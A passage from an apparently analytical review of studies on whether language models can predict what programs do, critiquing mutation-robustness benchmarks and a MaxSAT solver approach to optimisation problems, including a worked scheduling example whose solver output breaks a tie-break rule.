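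Written reasoning clearly still matters, as it did in the 2024 work. Turning reasoning on raised overall accuracy by 33 to 55 percentage points in the three models tested both ways. Longer runs are also still harder. In 2,397 comparisons of a shorter and a longer input to the same Python program, the answer went from correct to wrong on the longer input 528 times and from wrong to correct 147 times.

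The cause is less certain, because the longer inputs also changed the values, the branches taken and sometimes the length of the answer. Questions about variables also required a different output format, so the lower scores on those questions do not prove that models reach the final output by shortcuts. Chen and colleagues collected only one response per question, so they did not measure how much answers vary between attempts. They found no consistent link between errors and the number of branches in a program. They did not repeat the nested-loop experiment, so the sharp fall beyond quadratic complexity is still a finding about the older models only.

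Real library code may be much harder to follow. On 30 inputs to one routine from NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks, GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning got 6 of 120 answers right and every other setting got none. One routine cannot represent libraries in general, but this result shows how much a score can depend on the choice of programs.

Predicting what a program will do is also only part of understanding it. *The Path Not Taken* (Hasanov, Sibat and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 models which lines a program would run on a given input, and then how to change the input so that the program took a different branch. Models that did well on one task did not necessarily do well at getting both right. Some drop is inevitable, since a model that scores 80 per cent on each of two unrelated tasks would pass both only 64 per cent of the time. The second question is still useful, because programmers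 looking for bugs need to know what would make a program behave differently.

### Whether to let the model run the code

La Malfa and colleagues excluded interpreters to test the model alone. This is reasonable for studying what a model can do, but many coding products can now run programs. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Codoku* that output prediction is no longer a suitable test for agents that can run code, because they can get the answer with a few tool calls without understanding the program. A user who asks an agent what a script returns has little reason to care whether the agent could have worked it out without running it.

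Simulating code is still useful when running it is slow, unsafe or impossible. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) describes training models to predict the output of their own programs. The models could then choose among candidate solutions without running them, which improved correctness modestly, by up to 5.5 per cent.

Li and colleagues propose a test in which tools are allowed but not sufficient. A codoku, short for "code sudoku", is a program with missing variables, numbers and operators. The solver must fill the gaps so that the program returns a given result and follows a prescribed path. A small example has 16,200 possible fillings, six of them valid. The incomplete program cannot run, but an agent may run its own attempts, use an automatic checker or write a search program.

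They gave five models 300 new puzzles, with limits of one hour, $15 and 128 model requests per puzzle. The models solved between 39 and 77 per cent of the small puzzles, and the best solved 54 per cent of the large ones. These scores reflect an agent's tools and budget as well as its model, and an agent that writes a good search program may need to reason less about the puzzle itself. The scores are closer to what a user of a coding agent would experience, but measuring what the model can work out alone still requires a test without tools.

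## Kwiatkowska's tests of code reasoning, and her use of a solver

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska also ask models to predict what a program returns without running it, but they are testing robustness, meaning whether the answer stays the same when the program's text changes but its behaviour does not. They used 479 programming-contest solutions from a collection called LiveCodeBench and the 800 short functions of CRUXEval, which were written by another language model, Code Llama.

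### Five ways to rewrite a program

A semantics-preserving mutation turns a program *P* into a program *P′* such that *P′*(*x*) = *P*(*x*) for every input *x* in a set of tests. This doesn't prove that the programs always agree, but it is enough here because the model has to predict the output for a tested input.

Their running example adds up the even numbers in a list, so [1, 2, 3, 4] gives 6.

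```python
def f(nums):
    sum = 0
    for n in nums:        # take each number in turn
        if n % 2 == 0:    # even: add it
            sum += n
        else:             # odd: add nothing
            sum += 0
    return sum
```

| Mutation | Change to the example |
|---|---|
| Renaming a variable | `sum` becomes a random string, `uoWIfiQc` |
| Mirroring a comparison | `n % 2 == 0` becomes `0 == n % 2` |
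| Swapping branches | The condition becomes `not n % 2 == 0`, and the two additions trade places |
| Converting a loop | A `while` loop with a counter replaces the `for` loop |
| Unrolling a loop | The last pass through the `while` loop moves to a separate block after it |

The paper's printed listing of the unrolled loop contains an error. Orvalho (2026), in *From Brittle LLM Code Reasoning to MaxSAT-Based Verified Repairs*, the slides for a seminar, gives a correct version:

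```python
def f(nums):
    sum, i = 0, 0
    while i < (len(nums)-1):    # every number but the last
        n = nums[i]
        if n % 2 == 0:
            sum += n
        else:                   # odd: add nothing
            sum += 0
        i += 1
    if len(nums) > i:           # the last number, if there is one
        n = nums[i]
        if n % 2 == 0:
            sum += n
        else:                   # odd: add nothing
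            sum += 0
        i += 1
    return sum
```

Each rewritten program contains one mutation, and a program can have up to two rewritten versions for each type of mutation.

### Correct answers with flawed explanations

The model must give the output and an explanation. If the output is wrong, the model is told so in a second prompt and asked to try again, for up to five rounds. Mistral and SemCoder had only one attempt because they could not hold a conversation of more than one turn. In the third version of the paper, from 2026, three people labelled the reasoning blind, for the original LiveCodeBench programs only, to separate correct answers with sound explanations from lucky ones.

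| Model | Correct answers (%) | Share of correct answers with flawed reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 100.0 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.5 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 62.6 | 10.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 50.5 | 3.0 |
| SemCoder | 48.0 | 16.1 |
| Llama 3.2 | 38.6 | 55.1 |
| GraniteCode | 34.9 | 43.1 |
| CodeGemma | 33.2 | 44.7 |
| Mistral | 32.6 | 50.0 |

Llama 3.2 therefore gave a correct answer with a sound explanation for only about 17 per cent of the programs. Accuracy alone overstates how well the small models follow code. The two strongest models almost never gave a correct answer with a flawed explanation.

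These scores are not comparable with scores from a single attempt. GPT-5.2 gave 8.6 per cent of its correct answers only after feedback, so its accuracy on the first attempt was about 89 per cent. Feedback can also reveal the answer. One program checks whether "a" is the acronym of the words "an" and "apple". GraniteCode answered True, was told that this was wrong, and then gave the only other possible answer, False.

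The paper presents GraniteCode's second reply as an example of sound reasoning, but the reply gives the words' first letters as "an" when they are "aa". In another example, Llama 3.2 correctly counted seven whole numbers in the ranges 1 to 3 and 5 to 8, but listed only 1 and 2 for the first range, which would make six. The labellers may therefore have been too generous, and the true share of flawed explanations may be higher.

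### The reported drop of up to 70 per cent

The third version's most striking claim is that the performance of the best closed models falls by up to 70 per cent under mutations that don't change a program's behaviour. The 2025 version covered six open-weight models of at most 8 billion parameters and described their accuracy as "relatively stable" under single mutations. None of their scores fell by more than eight percentage points.

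The 2025 version gives SemCoder's accuracy on LiveCodeBench programs with unrolled loops as 48.0 per cent, the same as on the original programs. The third version gives 15.2 per cent. But for each type of mutation, both versions report the same figures for programs that SemCoder solved only after the mutation, which suggests that its answers are the same and the counting method changed.

The other scores support this, though the calculations here are not in the paper. Under unrolling, every model keeps between 24 and 33 per cent of its original LiveCodeBench score, whether it started at 33 per cent or at 100. Real fragility would probably not affect such different models so evenly. A simpler explanation is that many programs have no loop to unroll and the third version counts them as failures. If a share *c* of programs has an unrolled version and a model solves a share *a* of those, its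 reported score is *c* × *a*. SemCoder's two figures give *c* = 0.152/0.48, or about 0.32. Gemini 3's 29.6 per cent would then mean it solved about 93 per cent of the programs that had an unrolled version.

The paper does not state its denominator, so this is an inference. Anyone could check it if the code and data are released publicly, as promised in the 2025 version.

This objection can account for only part of the drop. GPT-5.2 solved 98.5 per cent of LiveCodeBench programs after renaming, so at least that share had a renamed version. Gemini 3, which had solved every original program, solved only 68.1 per cent after renaming. The same reasoning gives a minimum loss for Gemini 3 under each mutation, since at least as many programs must have had a rewritten version as the best model solved.

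| Mutation | Gemini 3 (%) | Best score of any model (%) | Minimum loss for Gemini 3 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming | 68.1 | 98.5 | 30.4 |
| Loop conversion | 55.3 | 72.4 | 17.1 |
| Swapped branches | 71.4 | 78.3 | 6.9 |
| Mirrored comparison | 76.0 | 81.0 | 5.0 |
| Unrolling | 29.6 | 29.6 | 0 |

For GPT-5.2, this method establishes no loss under any of the five mutations.

It is unclear why Gemini 3's score fell so much under renaming. The experiments had a 90-second time limit, and the tables on Orvalho's slides do not separate late or missing replies from wrong ones. Chen and colleagues allowed an hour for replies with high reasoning and calculated each score twice, once over the replies received and once over all questions. GPT-5.6 Sol at its lowest reasoning setting did not reply to 47 of 1,600 questions, so its two scores were 25.2 and 24.5 per cent.

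The raw replies to one of Orvalho's examples are also worth checking. The program starts with a set containing the number 1, adds numbers until the set has *n* members, and returns their sum. With *n* = 1, the loop never runs and the answer is 1. According to the slides, both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 failed this after the set's name was changed to a random string. That would be a surprising error for models that solved nearly all the original contest programs, and the full transcripts would show whether they miscalculated.

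### Programs solved only after a mutation

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska also measure stability by counting the programs a model solves in at least one version, original or rewritten. SemCoder solved 48.0 per cent of the LiveCodeBench originals but about 84.5 per cent in at least one version. They take the increase as a sign that the model responds to a program's text rather than its meaning.

Some of the increase may come from having more attempts. A model with an independent 48 per cent chance each time would solve 73 per cent of programs within two attempts, even if the code never changed. SemCoder reached 71.6 per cent when the renamed programs were added. Two renamed versions also give a model two chances to solve the same program, which may be why seven of the eight models on the slides scored higher after renaming.

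The missing control is repeated runs on the original code, with as many attempts as the model gets across the mutated versions. Repeated attempts raised scores on a related task in *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (2026), where models judged whether rewriting a program had introduced a fault. GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.805 with one attempt and 0.929 with five, while GPT-5.4 went from 0.938 to 0.973. GPT-5.4's results hardly changed when the researchers altered the test programs.

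Extra attempts are a less convincing explanation for SemCoder, which ran at temperature zero and would probably have repeated its answer to an identical prompt. Its answers probably changed because the text changed. But an extra blank line or a reworded instruction might have had the same effect, so a second control should change the prompt without changing the code. The count also leaves out programs that a model solved in their original form but failed after a mutation. An evaluator needs to count these too to tell instability from improvement.

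### The same models with the opposite result

In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) also tested renaming on CRUXEval with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and found that GPT-5.2 was the fragile one.

| Model | Orvalho: original (%) | Orvalho's slides: renamed (%) | Spiess and colleagues: original (%) | Same study: renamed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 86.0 | 87.0 | 99.2 | 75.8 |
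| Gemini 3 | 76.8 | 66.2 | 99.2 | 98.4 |

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska replaced names with random strings, asked for an explanation and allowed further attempts. Spiess and colleagues used common names from popular Python projects, which look natural but do not fit the program. They asked only for the answer and used the services' default settings. Even on the unchanged programs, the two studies' results differ by 13 points for GPT-5.2 and 22 for Gemini 3, so the test conditions matter at least as much as the renaming.

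Another result from Spiess and colleagues suggests that renaming did not specifically cause GPT-5.2's drop in accuracy. When they changed the prompt to mention data types and error messages, without changing the programs or inputs, its accuracy fell from 99.1 to 76.2 per cent, almost exactly as far as it had after renaming. The model may have memorised the benchmark in its usual form, or something about the first run may have been different, but the experiments do not show which.

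An auditor who used only the standard CRUXEval prompt, which never mentions errors, would also have concluded wrongly that GPT-5.2 could not recognise a crash. When an input made a program crash, the model predicted the right error in only 14.8 per cent of cases with that prompt, but in 80.6 per cent when the prompt included an instruction and an example about errors.

Spiess and colleagues also propose a stricter score, the share of programs for which a model gets every one of several inputs right. With ten new inputs per program, 79.6 per cent of GPT-5.2's answers were correct, but it got all ten right for only 56.1 per cent of programs. Gemini 3 Pro got all ten right for 97.2 per cent. The stricter score is useful to someone who wants to rely on a model's account of a particular program, because a single correct prediction may be luck.

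Harmless rewriting is also a milder test than deliberate deception. *CodeCrash* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used the same two collections but added misleading natural language as well as structural changes. The reasoning model QwQ-32B generated more than 12,000 unnecessary tokens in response. A model that fails this test may be relying on a false comment rather than the code, which is a different weakness from failing to follow a renamed variable.

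A later paper, *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026), cites the Oxford study as evidence that mutations of this kind destabilise output predictions, which is a weaker claim than a 70 per cent drop. The data support the weaker claim for some models and settings, but they do not support ranking GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 by robustness.

### Leaving the search to a solver

None of these scores comes from an agent that can run code. In a pilot study reported in *Codoku*, GLM 5.2, working as a coding agent, solved each of the 1,600 CRUXEval tasks within five minutes. The tasks include finding inputs as well as predicting outputs. In the MaxSAT paper of May 2026, Orvalho, Kwiatkowska, Alenyà and Manyà also let the model write a program, and they leave the hardest part of the reasoning to an exact solver.

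The mandatory conditions of a MaxSAT problem are its hard conditions, and each optional, or soft, condition has a weight *w*ᵢ. The solver minimises

total penalty = Σ *w*ᵢ*v*ᵢ,

where *v*ᵢ is 1 if the solution violates soft condition *i* and 0 if it does not. In the paper's small example, at least one of *x*₁ and *x*₂ must be true, and *x*₂ requires *x*₃. Making *x*₁ true costs 1 and making *x*₃ true costs 3. The best solution makes only *x*₁ true, at a cost of 1, because choosing *x*₂ instead would force *x*₃ and cost 3.

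The model receives a description of the problem in plain language and, in one version of the method, first writes a plan of the variables and conditions. It then writes Python code that encodes the problem and calls RC2, an exact MaxSAT solver. Orvalho and colleagues tested this on 25 problems from each of three families. In the first, the task is to find the largest set of points in a network with no two connected. In the second, it is to produce a schedule, and in the third, to find a collection of sets with low total weight that covers every required item. Each problem has one version without preferences and three with different preferences, which makes 300 instances.

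To score an answer, the researchers compare it with their own reference encoding. They accept any solution that meets the hard conditions and has the lowest possible penalty. These are the acceptance rates for scheduling:

| Model | Direct answer (%) | Chain of thought (%) | Python without a solver (%) | MaxSAT, no plan (%) | MaxSAT with plan (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 1 | 14 | 44 | 59 |
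| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 41 | 56 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 9 | 8 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 0 | 0 | 0 | 22 | 4 |

The gain for the two strongest models is far too large to be chance, but the gap between them could be. Set cover was easier. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 87 per cent with a plan and 34 per cent when it answered directly. The comparison favours using a solver over not using one, but does not show that MaxSAT is better than another exact method, because the Python baseline could not use any solver or constraint-satisfaction method.

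The problems became much harder once users had preferences, which are the reason for using this method, but the averages obscure this. On scheduling with a plan, GPT-5.5 solved 92 per cent of the problems without preferences but only 20 per cent of those with either of the two hardest kinds of preference. Since the solver is exact, these failures point to the model's encoding or code. A user would often have no warning, because the solver still returns an optimal solution when the encoding is wrong.

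Planning first made some weaker models worse. Qwen3-Coder fell from 22 to 4 per cent on scheduling and from 49 to 29 per cent on set cover. For one kind of scheduling preference, it could describe an encoding but could not turn it into working code. It solved nothing with its own plans, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each solved 92 per cent with plans that Qwen3-Coder had written.

The paper is inconsistent about what feedback the models received. According to the main text, they received only execution and formatting errors, never the result of the check against the reference encoding. However, the feedback prompt in the appendix also covers solutions that ran but were not optimal. If the models were told that a solution was not optimal, the scores overstate what the method could achieve for a user without a reference answer.

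### A schedule that misses part of the request

In the paper's opening example, an answer can pass the check and still not be what the user asked for. Six jobs, J0 to J5, must each start in a different slot from 0 to 7. J3 and J2 must come before J1, and J5 must come before J0 and J4. Each job has a preferred latest start, and starting later incurs a penalty. If several schedules tie for the lowest penalty, the user wants the one with the earliest J0, then the earliest J1, and so on.

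| Job | Preferred latest start | GPT-5.5 with chain of thought | GPT-5.5 with the solver | Earliest schedule with the lowest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| J1 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| J2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| J3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| J4 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| J5 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The chain-of-thought answer is invalid because it puts J1 before J2. The solver's answer meets every hard condition and misses only J1's deadline, which no schedule can meet because J1 has to follow two other jobs and cannot start at 0. The penalty is therefore as low as possible, as the paper reports.

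But the solver's schedule breaks the tie-break rule. The schedule in the last column, which is not in the paper, has the same penalty and starts J0 at 1 instead of 4. It is also the earliest possible. J0 cannot start before 1, because J5 must precede it, and starting J1 at 4 would make J3 or J4 miss its deadline. The solver's answer breaks the rule however "earliest" is defined, since every job in it could start one slot sooner without raising the penalty.

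The solver correctly minimised the penalty that GPT-5.5 had encoded. The scoring rule accepts any schedule with the lowest penalty, so the benchmark does not test the tie-break. Orvalho and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee covers only the encoding.

A program can apply the missing rule by fixing the penalty at its minimum, then minimising J0's start, then J1's, and so on through the list. Noticing that a rule is missing is harder than adding it. To catch omissions, an evaluator can list every requirement in the original request, including tie-breaks, and check the final answer against each one with code that the model did not write.
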